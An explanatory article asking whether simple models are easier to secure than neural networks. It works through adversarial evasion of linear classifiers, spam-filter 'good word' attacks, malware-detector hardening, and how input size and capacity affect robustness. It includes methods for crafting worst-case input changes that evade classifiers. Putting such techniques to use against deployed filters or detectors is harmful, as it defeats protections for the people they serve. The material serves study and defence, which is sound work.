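# Model size and attack surface: are simple models easier to secure than neural networks?

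## The claim and what it assumes

A machine learning model is a formula with numbers, called parameters, that a computer sets by fitting them to examples. The smallest models in everyday use have about a dozen parameters, and large language models have hundreds of billions. Attackers have found ways to fool, corrupt and copy models of every size, and to extract private data from them. According to common advice, a model with fewer parameters gives an attacker fewer points to exploit, so a linear regression should be easier to secure than a neural network. The idea has respectable origins in software security, and official British guidance contains a careful version of it. Whether it holds depends on what the attacker wants to do and what people mean by a simple model.

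### Three models with the same ten inputs

Suppose a bank records ten facts about each loan applicant (income, age, existing debts and so on) as the numbers x₁ to x₁₀. These are the model's inputs, or features. A linear regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

The output ŷ is a quantity, such as the amount the applicant will fail to repay. Training sets the ten weights and the constant b, so the model has 11 parameters.

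A logistic regression answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant will default. It computes the same kind of weighted sum, here written z, and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the bank refuses every applicant with p above one half, it refuses exactly those with z above zero. The squeezing step adds no parameters, so the count is still 11. Despite its name, logistic regression is normally used for classification. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes classification from regression by its discrete outputs. Both methods are linear models because the score behind the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

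A neural network puts a layer of intermediate quantities, called hidden units, between the inputs and the score. A small one with 16 hidden units computes

hⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼ₁₀x₁₀) for j = 1 to 16

z = c + v₁h₁ + … + v₁₆h₁₆

Each hidden unit has ten weights and a constant, which makes 176 parameters, and the final sum adds 17, for a total of 193. With d inputs and m hidden units, the formula is m(d + 2) + 1. Without the "max" step, the network would be a linear model, in which an extra pound of income changes the score by the same amount for every applicant. The "max" step switches a unit off for some applicants and on for others, so extra income can count for a lot when debts are high and for almost nothing when they are low.

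A model's capacity is the range of functions it can represent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Machine learning principles*, ties capacity to both the architecture, meaning the kind of model and how its parts connect, and the number of tuneable parameters. The parameter count alone does not determine capacity. Without the "max", the network above would still have 193 parameters, but its two layers of sums would reduce algebraically to a single weighted sum of the ten inputs, giving it the same capacity as the 11-parameter model.

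### Attack surface and economy of mechanism

The phrase "attack surface" comes from conventional software. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing two versions of a system by counting the "attack opportunities" in each instead of bugs or vulnerability reports. The more opportunities a system exposes, the more likely an attack is to succeed. The advice about parameters uses the same kind of counting.

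Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned the idea into a definition with three components. Methods are the pieces of a program through which data enters or leaves. Channels, such as network connections, are the means by which an attacker reaches the program. Untrusted data items, such as configuration files, are data that the program uses and an attacker can also access. Together, these make up the attack surface, the places where an attacker can put something into a system, take something out of it or change it.

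Manadhata and colleagues also warned against simply counting these places, which they called "naive" and misleading because it treats every place as equally useful to an attacker. They weighted each place by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort needed to access it. A software method that runs with full administrator rights therefore counts for more than one that runs with few. They meant the measure for comparing similar systems, such as two mail servers, and noted that a large surface does not imply many flaws. The measure also does not cover side channels, which are indirect traces, such as timing, that let an attacker infer what a system is doing.

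In the bank example, branch staff send ten numbers to the model over a network and receive a decision. Under this definition, the methods are the functions that accept the numbers and return the decision, the channel is the network connection, and the data items are the training records and the file of trained parameters, provided an attacker can reach them. Replacing the logistic regression with the 193-parameter network adds or removes no functions, connections or files. An attacker who gains permission to overwrite the parameter file can change every parameter in it, whether there are 11 or 11 billion. Manadhata and colleagues weight a data item by its type, because some types can carry executable code. By that reasoning, the format of the model file could matter much more than the number of parameters it holds.

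The advice rests on an older principle that holds up better. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for computer security, starting with "economy of mechanism": keep the design as simple and small as possible. They explained, on a page that Levchenko (2017) reproduced in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university security course, that a mistake in a protection mechanism opens a path that nobody notices in normal use, because normal users do not look for improper paths. Finding the mistake requires reading the software line by line or physically examining the hardware, which only works when the design is small. This reasoning does not depend on the number of points of attack. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* similarly summarizes the principle as meaning that a simpler design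 is easier to test and validate.

So economy of mechanism is a principle about checking. Saltzer and Schroeder also meant it particularly for the parts of a system that control access, which arguably include spam filters and malware detectors. The principle may still be good advice for a model that predicts loan losses, though such a model doesn't control access.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the common argument runs:

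1. Each parameter of a model is a point of attack.
2. A model with fewer parameters therefore has fewer points of attack.
3. A system with fewer points of attack is easier to secure.
4. A linear regression has fewer parameters than a neural network, so it is easier to secure.

The second premise follows from the first by arithmetic. The third is a fair rule of thumb, and Manadhata and colleagues call it prudent to choose the system with the smaller surface, as long as the points are weighted and the systems do similar jobs. The fourth is usually true when both models take the same inputs. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the first premise, and testing it means looking at what attackers actually interact with.

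In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves a trained model unchanged but alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they usually require the change to be small enough that the input still looks like the original. For example, a loan applicant might slightly misstate three of the ten facts on a form, just enough to change the model's decision.

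Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters training data to make the resulting model worse in general or make it fail on chosen cases. Such tampering can also create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input, while the model performs normally the rest of the time. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs.

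Two other attacks need only the model's answers. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to rebuild the model or a close copy. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data, for example whether a named person was among a hospital's patients. In a related attack, model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct training records from the model's answers.

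Finally, an attacker can tamper with the stored model or with the software and hardware around it. This is the only case in which the parameters are under attack.

NIST sorts attacks on predictive models by six attacker capabilities: query access, and control of the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use, the training labels (or the lack of such control), and the source code. Only "model control" means control of the parameters. NIST finds attacks that use it most common in federated learning, where many participants send updates to a shared model, and in the supply chain, where a supplier hands over a model that already contains something malicious. In both settings the attacker can change many parameters at once. Some attacks target single stored weights, and the number of parameters might matter directly for those, but they are a small part of the field.

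Parameters also matter to attackers as information. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. NIST also recognises a range of gray-box cases in between. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) estimates in *Input threats* that an evasion attack takes thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model, and typically about a tenth as many when the attacker knows everything. It can take no queries to the target if the attacker develops the attack on a similar model and then transfers it. For extraction, OWASP ties the number of queries to the diversity of the inputs. These rules of thumb are too rough to rely on heavily, but none of them uses parameter count. A short list of parameters is, if anything, easier to steal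 and use than a long one.

Real attackers may ignore a model's mathematics. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier expects them to break in through the conventional software, memory and networks on which the model runs. A linear regression on a badly secured server is exposed to such attacks, just as a neural network would be.

The same point explains some of the praise for small language models. IT Brew's *The security case for small language models* (2024) reports on a webinar where an analyst, Tamersoy, said their primary advantage was "true local hosting". A small model can run on an organisation's own machines, so the organisation's data need not go anywhere else. This reduces the attack surface by removing a channel, but the reduction comes from where the model runs, and an organisation with enough hardware could get it with a large model too. The Gartner analysts at the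 webinar used "small" for language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a "small" model can have up to roughly 900 million times as many parameters as the bank's linear regression. Connections between models can also cancel the benefit. Semiconductor Engineering's *Small Language Models Create New Security Risks* warns that small models which interact with one another, within a device or across several, widen the attack surface in unpredictable ways.

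Attackers also target simple models. NIST cites poisoning attacks designed for linear regression as well as for neural networks, and O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* catalogues possible weaknesses and defences, particularly for traditional models, including linear ones.

### Fewer parameters or fewer inputs

The argument seems to work in one case, a linear model with a single output. Such a model has one parameter per input, plus the constant, so shrinking it means removing inputs. An attacker can put something into the system through an input, so the smaller model has a smaller attack surface. Removing inputs also lowers the parameter count, but that isn't what reduces the attack surface.

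A neural network breaks the link. Its designer can add hidden units indefinitely without giving an attacker a single extra input to alter.

| Model | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on ten facts about an applicant | 10 | 11 |
| Network with 16 hidden units on the same facts | 10 | 193 |
| Network with 1,600 hidden units on the same facts | 10 | 19,201 |
| Logistic regression on counts of 50,000 different words | 50,000 | 50,001 |

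The last row describes a plausible spam filter. It is a linear model, which most people would call the simplest kind, but it has more parameters than either network and 50,000 inputs that the sender of an email can change. It would rank as the hardest of the four to secure if we went by parameter count, but level with the bank's logistic regression if we went by type of model.

The rule of "inputs plus one" applies to the features that the model receives, which may differ from the raw facts that an attacker controls. If the bank feeds its logistic regression the ten facts, their ten squares and the 45 products of pairs, the model has 66 parameters, but an applicant still has at most ten things to lie about. If the bank gets six of those facts from a credit agency, the applicant controls only the other four. For evasion, a defender should count the inputs that an outsider can change, and can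 often reduce that number without changing the model.

The three ten-input models may still differ in how easy they are to fool. The larger network can respond to the same ten numbers in far more complicated ways, and an attacker may be able to exploit some of them. This is a better argument than the one about points of attack.

### Capacity relative to data

The NCSC makes this better argument in principle 2.4 of its guidance, on choosing a model. It says that a model's capacity should fit the size and variety of the dataset. A model with too little capacity performs poorly, while one with too much may perform and generalise well but still be more open to exploitation. The NCSC gives three examples: the model is more likely to memorise its training data, attackers can hide malware in the spare capacity, and the model behaves unreliably over a larger share of possible inputs when the training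 data don't cover them adequately.

Training determines a model's behaviour only near its training examples. If the bank has never lent to anyone under 20 with a very high income, nothing in the data determines how the model should treat such an applicant. A linear model extends the same slope, so its answer may be badly wrong but is at least predictable. A flexible network can give almost any answer there, and an attacker can search for inputs that produce a useful one.

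The claim is about capacity relative to data, so it doesn't set a safe number of parameters. Trained on a hundred past loans, the 193-parameter network has more parameters than records and could probably fit every record exactly. Researchers call such a model overparameterised. Trained on a million loans, it has more than 5,000 records for each parameter, so memorisation is less of a worry. For regression, the NCSC mentions a "1-in-10" rule of thumb, which statisticians usually read as ten cases for each input. By that rule, the bank's linear regression would need about a hundred records, and with only twenty it too would have too much capacity for its data.

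The claim is also hedged, since the NCSC says only that the three dangers may occur and gives no measurements. A model with excess capacity can still score well on ordinary tests, so a developer who checks only accuracy may never notice the problem.

The NCSC advises developers to try a range of architectures from the bottom up, starting with classical and highly interpretable techniques where possible, and to use a neural network only as a deliberate choice justified by the project's requirements. Developers who do need one can consider pruning, which removes unnecessary weights or units after training, though the NCSC cautions that pruning can harm performance and has mostly been tried in academic research. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, an earlier NCSC and CISA document with many more signatories, is more cautious. It states that architecture and parameter count affect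 how robust a model is to changes in its inputs, but not whether larger models are better or worse, and adds only that "there may be benefits" to simpler, more transparent models.

OWASP's SMALL MODEL control gives only narrow support to the claim that simple models are easier to secure. The control keeps a model too small to store detail about individual training records. OWASP recommends it against model inversion and membership inference, the two attacks that depend on such detail, but not against evasion, prompt injection or model extraction. For the same purpose, OWASP prefers linear models and naive Bayes classifiers (another simple statistical method) to neural networks and decision trees. It also suggests regularisation, a training penalty on extreme parameter values that constrains a model without removing parameters.

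Decision trees are hard to classify if simplicity is treated as a single quality. A tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow by hand, but one that keeps splitting until each branch holds one record has stored its training data about as literally as a model can.

### Harder to attack and easier to check

A model is harder to attack if an attacker needs more effort, access or luck to achieve a given result. It is easier to check if its owner can work out, before or after an attack, what the model will do. People often conflate the two when they argue that simple models are more secure. Economy of mechanism supports the claim that simple models are easier to check, and so does much of the NCSC's case for interpretable models. An owner who understands a model can spot anomalous behaviour, better predict how the model will react to unfamiliar inputs, and tell where it needs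 other controls.

In the bank's case, a reviewer with the logistic regression's 11 parameters can see that a one-year difference in "time at current address", which applicants report themselves, changes the score as much as £4,000 of income. The reviewer can then have the bank ask for proof of address. An applicant who obtains the parameters can learn the same thing just as quickly, and benefits more from it until the bank starts asking for proof.

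## How a linear model is fooled by small changes to its input

An applicant who knows the bank's 11 parameters need not stop at one misleading answer. Suppose the bank has put the ten facts on a common scale, and an applicant can shade each of them by up to ε without anyone noticing. Because the score z is a weighted sum, changing fact i by δᵢ changes it by wᵢδᵢ. To bring the score down as far as possible, the applicant lowers every fact that has a positive weight by ε and raises every fact that has a negative weight by ε. Each change takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and together they take off

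ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀|)

No other combination of changes within the limit lowers the score further, because every term is already at its minimum. The applicant needs to know only the signs of the weights to choose these changes. If the weights average 0.3 in size and ε is 0.1, the score falls by 0.3, and the bank approves anyone whose score would otherwise have been between 0 and 0.3.

### The worst case under different limits

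The limit ε is the attack's perturbation budget, and it means little without a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, which suits an applicant who can slightly misstate every answer. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary distance between the old input and the new one (the square root of the sum of squared changes). The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, which suits an attacker who can alter a few features a lot.

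In general, an attacker who can change the input by at most ε in the ℓp norm can move the score by at most ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This limit follows from Hölder's inequality, and some allowed change always reaches it. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, which is why the applicant's best attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, so an attacker limited in the ℓ1 norm can do no better than to change only the feature with the largest absolute weight. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

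For linear regression the same reasoning gives the worst prediction error. Write the ordinary error as e = y − w·x − b, where y is the true value. A change δ turns it into e − w·δ, and the attacker can give w·δ any value from −ε‖w‖_q to +ε‖w‖_q. The best choice has the opposite sign to e, so the two parts add up and the worst squared error is

(|y − w·x − b| + ε‖w‖_q)²

Ribeiro and Schön (2022) proved in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* that a linear model's average squared error under attack is between one and two times the sum of its ordinary squared error and ε²‖w‖_q², where ε is the largest change the attacker can make to the input and ‖w‖_q is the size of the weights. An owner can therefore estimate the error under attack from the test error and the size of the weights, without running any attacks. No formula this simple exists for neural networks.

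The choice of norm can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one model relies on a single feature with a weight of 0.2, and another on 100 features with weights of 0.02 each. If the features are independent and each has a variance of 1, both models' scores naturally vary with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| What the attacker may do | Shift with one weight of 0.2 | Shift with 100 weights of 0.02 |
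|---|---|---|
| Move every feature by up to 0.1 (ℓ∞) | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Move the whole input a distance of 0.1 (ℓ2) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Move features by a total of 1 (ℓ1) | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Which model is easier to secure depends on what the attacker can do. The one-feature model is ten times safer against an attacker who can change every feature slightly, but ten times more exposed to one who can change a single feature completely.

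### Why the number of inputs matters

If the weights stay at 0.02, ε stays at 0.1, and the attacker can change every feature, adding features makes the attack stronger. With 100 features, the attack shifts the score by 0.1 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.2. The natural spread of the score is 0.02 × √100, also 0.2, so the attack moves the score by one standard deviation and changes the decision only for inputs that were already fairly near the threshold. With 10,000 features, the shift is 20 and the natural spread is 2. A shift of ten standard deviations is enough to push almost any input across the threshold.

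In general, with d features and weights of size m, an attacker who changes each feature by ε can shift the model's score by εdm. The scores of unaltered inputs have a spread of m√d, so the ratio of shift to spread is ε√d. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the weights, because halving them all halves both the shift and the spread.

Random errors of the same size do far less harm, because they mostly cancel. If each of the 10,000 features moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.2, a hundredth of the shift the attacker causes. An owner who tests the model with random noise could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is robust to attack.

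The √d rule depends on the features being independent. If all 10,000 features were copies of one measurement and had the same weight, the natural spread would be 200 and the attack's shift of 20 would hardly matter. Real data fall in between. For instance, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values.

### Handwritten digits

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried the attack on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images, so the model had 784 inputs and 785 parameters. It misclassified 1.6% of the images before the attack and 99% after they moved each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of its weight.

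A change of a quarter of the range from black to white is large enough for anyone to see. The researchers argue that it is acceptable because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. The pattern they added was the most damaging one possible within that limit, but it did not look like a 3 or a 7 to a human observer.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too much like linear models. Other researchers at the time suspected that the networks were extremely nonlinear or had overfitted their training data. But a linear model with enough inputs already has adversarial examples, and designers deliberately build modern networks from nearly linear pieces because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested their explanation with the fast gradient sign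 method, an attack that treats the network as if it were linear around the input and moves every feature by ε in whichever direction increases the error. The method is exact for logistic regression and only approximate for a network, but it still made a network with piecewise-linear units misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the line from an input to its adversarial version. It found significant nonlinear behaviour even over such short distances, and more of it in the attack's direction than in a random one. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples in networks. But a network can cross many linear pieces while its overall slope stays roughly the same, and then the linear approximation would still predict the attack's effect quite well. The dispute doesn't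 affect the arithmetic for linear models, which is a proof that the 3s and 7s illustrate.

### Spam filters, a decade earlier

People had been attacking linear models for profit well before this. In lecture slides, Goodfellow (2016) starts his timeline of adversarial examples with a 2004 paper by Dalvi and others on fooling a spam filter. In 2005, Lowd and Meek measured how little a spammer needs to do to get past a filter, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*.

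Two spam filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy (another name for logistic regression), were trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both compute a weighted sum over just under 290,000 features, mostly words. A spammer can't easily remove the sales pitch, but can add words typical of legitimate email, which have negative weights. The spammer wants to add as few words as possible, so the most negative weights matter more than the sum of them all.

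Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list of these words, a spammer who had never tested a message against the filter needed to add 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 to get half past logistic regression.

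Spammers who could send test messages did even better. They could start with a message that the filter only just classified as spam, add one word at a time and note which words got it through. After about 4,000 queries, 20 added words were enough to get spam past a logistic regression filter. A longer search that also ranked the words took about 69,000 queries and reduced the number to 9. After a similar search, getting past a naive Bayes filter took 29 words. Logistic regression was more accurate, missing 31% fewer spam messages, partly because it gave some words very large weights. Its most negative weight was nearly five times the size of naive Bayes's. Both filters were linear models with the same features, so parameter count cannot explain why one was easier to fool.

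Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found to work well. Before retraining, the strongest attack got almost all of the blocked spam past the logistic regression filter. After they retrained the filter on newer messages that included disguised spam, the attack had almost no effect, because the filter no longer treated the overused words as signs of legitimate email. They called the experiment preliminary, and it didn't give the spammers a chance to find new words. In practice, the defence depends on retraining the filter faster than spammers can adapt.

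### Image size and parameter count

Images allow a cleaner test of whether the number of inputs matters, since the same picture can have few pixels or many. Goodfellow and colleagues had reasoned that an attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), because the weights do not usually stay the same size as inputs are added.

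The argument starts with one unit connected to d inputs. Developers normally start training with random weights of typical size 1/√d, so that the unit's output varies by the same amount however many inputs it has. The absolute values of the weights then add up to about d × 1/√d = √d, so an attack that moves every input by ε shifts the output by about ε√d. This matches the ratio in the worked example, where dividing by the natural spread had the same effect as shrinking the weights. The researchers proved that the same √d growth holds for a wide class of networks before training, almost regardless of how their layers connect.

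Researchers tested whether the effect of input size persists after training by enlarging small colour photographs, 32 pixels on each side, to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained a separate network for each size, all with the same number of parameters. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size, but vulnerability rose with √d, where d is the number of input values. Because the networks became easier to fool while their parameter count stayed fixed, this is direct evidence against using parameter count to measure exposure to evasion.

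The enlarged images contained no new information. A network could have divided each original weight among the copies of a pixel and been no more vulnerable than before, but ordinary training didn't produce such a network. Adversarial training, which trains a model to classify attacked inputs correctly, reduced the added vulnerability and at high strength removed it, though accuracy had started to fall by then.

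Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank large images of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to between 64 and 400 pixels on each side. They trained 192 networks across four architectures and four defence settings, including no defence, and measured the mean squared change per pixel that an attacker needed to succeed on 90% of images. For the most robust network at each size, the change needed at the largest size was smaller than at the smallest size by a factor of about 6 on the food images and more than 20 on the AI-generated ones.

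Both studies found that larger images are easier to attack and that adversarial training helps, but they agree less closely on how quickly vulnerability grows with image size. By the √d rule, the mean squared change needed to fool a network should fall about 39-fold as images grow from 64 to 400 pixels on a side, because the number of inputs grows by that factor. For the undefended networks for food and AI-generated images, the 2026 measurements imply falls ranging from about 6-fold to about 130-fold, so the rule is probably good only for a rough estimate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the architecture or the geometry of the data is responsible.

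The smallest possible input is not necessarily the best choice, because shrinking an image also removes information the model could have used. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness generally fell as images grew, but that under most of the attacks tested, it was also worse for very small images. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs that really were 256 pixels wide, adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full images than on shrunken copies.

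### Hardening a linear classifier

Regularisation keeps the weights small, but it makes a classifier harder to fool only if it reduces the relevant norm of the weights by a larger factor than it reduces the scores. The smallest ε that flips a decision is |z| / ‖w‖_q, so shrinking every weight and the constant by the same factor leaves it unchanged. When Lowd and Meek regularised their logistic regression more strongly, a spammer needed 60% to 100% more words. That was still fewer than naive Bayes required, and Lowd and Meek expected even stronger regularisation to reduce accuracy.

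In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) designed a defense against attackers who can change only a few features. They worked on Drebin, which detects malicious Android apps using a linear support vector machine. This type of classifier places its boundary as far as it can from the training examples. Drebin's features record whether an app contains particular items, such as a request for permission to send text messages. An attacker can add features fairly safely, for example by inserting code that never runs, but removing them is harder and a mistake can break the app. The more features the attacker has to change, the less likely the malware is to keep working.

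The researchers therefore put upper and lower limits on every weight during training, so that the model could not rely heavily on a few features. They kept 10,000 features, trained on 30,000 apps and simulated an attacker who knew every weight. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps, the original model's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features, while the hardened model's rate fell that far only after fifteen changes. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, though the ratio of fifteen to two is seven and a half. Without an attack, the hardened model detected only slightly less malware than the original.

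The defence fails if an attacker changes enough features to make a malicious app look almost exactly like a harmless one to the detector. No choice of weights or learning algorithm can then separate the two, so the only remedy is to choose features that are harder to fake.

These results contradict the common advice about parameters, because the safer model had more working parameters, many of them redundant. Demontis and colleagues point out a trade-off between security and sparsity. A sparse model, in which most weights are zero, is compact and easy to read, but an attacker can defeat it by changing the few features it uses.

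### Adversarially trained regression

For a linear model, adversarial training doesn't require anyone to generate attacked inputs. The developer can put the worst-case formula straight into the training objective and choose the weights that minimise the sum, over all training records, of

(|y − w·x − b| + ε‖w‖_q)²

This is a convex problem, meaning that it has no false minima in which a solver could get stuck. The equivalent for logistic regression, with the two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1 and an attacker who can move every feature by ε, is to minimise the sum of

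log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

This resembles ordinary ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the total loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues note that the attacker's term is inside the loss for each record, so it fades once the model classifies that record correctly by a wide margin, whereas a regularisation penalty never fades. They also warn that adversarial training will worsen the fit of a model that already fits its data poorly. A linear model may lack the capacity to do better.

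*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) showed that training against an attacker who can slightly change every feature produces sparse models, whereas evenly spread weights helped against Android malware. The difference arises because how far an attacker can shift the model's output depends on the dual norm of the weights. When the attacker can change every feature, that norm is the sum of the absolute weights, so training drives many of them to zero. A malware author's effect depends on the largest weights, so the defender evens them out. Training against the wrong kind of attacker could therefore make the model easier to fool.

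They also found a problem with adversarially training overparameterised models, which usually have many ways to fit their data exactly. Until ε reaches a certain threshold, adversarial training always gives the exact fit with the smallest norm, so raising ε to get more robustness has no effect on the model. At the threshold, the solution changes abruptly.

### When extra features help

Adding features to a linear regression can make it more accurate but much less robust. Ribeiro and Schön give an example with many weak features, each containing a small amount of the quantity to predict, plus noise. Combining m of them averages out the noise, so the mean squared error is 1/m. But the absolute weights add up to √m, so an attacker who can move every feature by ε can shift the prediction by ε√m. With ε = 0.1, going from 100 features to 10,000 cuts the mean squared error without an attack from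 0.01 to 0.0001, but increases the shift an attacker can cause from 1 to 10.

The example is less alarming than it looks because each feature gets smaller as m grows, while the attacker's ε stays the same. With 10,000 features, the attacker moves each one by about seven times its natural variation, which would be hard to miss. If we rescale the features to a variance of 1 and let the attacker move each by 0.1, the shift is about 0.14 however many features there are. The √d rule doesn't apply because the features all reflect the same underlying quantity and so are far from independent.

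Extra features can even help when the attacker's total change to the input is limited in the ℓ2 norm. With more features than training records, the usual method picks the exact fit whose weights have the smallest ℓ2 norm, and extra features let it spread the same prediction over more and smaller weights. In one simulation by Ribeiro and Schön, adding features beyond the number of training records made the model more accurate and more robust to ℓ2 attacks, but steadily more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. Part of the benefit comes from the fixed ℓ2 limit, which allows less change per feature as the number of features grows.

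When the bank adds a fact that applicants report themselves, the weight of that fact is added to the sum that limits the attack. A fact from the credit agency adds nothing to that sum and may even make the model safer, because training can move weight onto it and away from the answers that applicants control.

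## Why resisting altered inputs can require a larger model

A smaller model with the same ten inputs usually has less capacity, so it may be unable to represent the functions that are hardest to fool. Researchers have proved that this can happen, though several of the proofs concern capacity rather than the number of parameters.

### Staying constant near each example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who attacked the handwritten 3s and 7s, also argued that a linear model can't stay constant near each training example while giving different examples different outputs. If a model's output is constant in a region around an example, altering the example within that region can't change the model's decision. But a linear score has the same slope everywhere, so if it is flat near one applicant, all its weights are zero and every applicant gets the same score.

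A network can be flat in some places and steep in others. Suppose there is only one feature, with one training example at 0 and another at 1. Two hidden units are enough to compute

z = 5 max(0, x − 0.4) − 5 max(0, x − 0.6)

which is exactly 0 for any x up to 0.4 and exactly 1 for any x from 0.6. An attacker who can move x by 0.4 can't change the output for either example at all. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, supports the argument with the universal approximation theorem, under which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can come as close as desired to any continuous function. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it.

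The argument is weaker for classification, because a classifier's score can change without changing the decision as long as it stays on the same side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the linear score z = x gives the same decision as the network above for every x. A linear classifier can therefore resist every change within the budget if the two classes are far enough apart. The network has an advantage when there are many features, because it can flatten each one before adding them up, so that small changes disappear instead of accumulating.

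### A task that no linear classifier can do robustly

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses this advantage in a proof. Each example in the task belongs to class +1 or −1, with equal probability. It has n features, and each feature independently equals the class with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A single feature predicts the class only slightly better than chance, but a linear classifier that adds up all the features and takes the sign is accurate. With 10,000 features, the sum averages 200 toward the correct class, with a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier is right about 98% of the time. Random noise of up to 0.5 on each feature barely changes its accuracy. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.5 toward the wrong class shifts the sum by 5,000, and the classifier gets practically every example wrong.

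The remedy is to round each feature to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, before adding. A change of 0.5 can't take a feature past zero, so rounding undoes the attack and accuracy stays at 98%. No linear classifier comes close to that accuracy under attack. Nakkiran proved that an attacker can make any linear classifier err on at least a fixed share of examples, however many features there are. For changes of up to 0.5, the proof guarantees a share of only about 11%, but linear classifiers that resist the attack better are less accurate on unaltered inputs. One that uses a single feature withstands the attack but is right only 51% of the time. Adding up three features raises ordinary accuracy to 51.5% but cuts accuracy under attack to 13%, because the attacker fails only when all three features have the correct sign.

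Researchers often find that more robust classifiers are less accurate, and some have argued that this trade-off is inherent in the tasks. Nakkiran's example shows another possible explanation, which is that the classifiers are too simple. This explanation assumes that robust classifiers exist for real tasks, which Nakkiran defends by pointing out that people seem to recognise images robustly.

Rounding changes the kind of function the classifier computes but adds no trained parameters, so the robust classifier in this task has as many weights as the fragile one. An owner could keep a linear model and round its inputs, but only where genuine values are far apart compared with how far an attacker can shift them. If the bank rounded incomes to the nearest £10,000, an applicant just below a cut-off could still cross it by slightly overstating their income.

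Nakkiran acknowledged that rounding might seem an unsatisfying answer and built a second task in which no such shortcut works. The input is a string of bits, plus one extra feature that gives the right answer at a strength of ε. A simple classifier reads the extra feature and is always right. An attacker who can change the input by up to ε can erase that feature, and a robust classifier then has to work out the answer from the bits. If the answers come from a random table, the work grows exponentially with the number of bits, and for 30 bits the table has about a billion entries. Nakkiran considers such a task unlikely in nature, but the same reasoning applies to any function that is too hard for networks of a given size. We would need to study real tasks to learn how often they have an easy but fragile feature of this kind.

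### Small networks under adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a geometric reason to expect real tasks to need extra capacity. A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the squares that show how far an attacker can move each point. Separating the squares then requires a more complicated boundary.

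They trained networks on MNIST digits against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that starts from a random change and takes many small steps to increase the error, keeping the total change within the budget. Their first network had two layers of filters (small pattern detectors), with 2 filters in the first and 4 in the second, followed by 64 hidden units. They then kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary images, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read the results as a jump in accuracy under attack from about 10%, the level of chance for ten digits, to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters. Accuracy reached about 95% at 3 million parameters.

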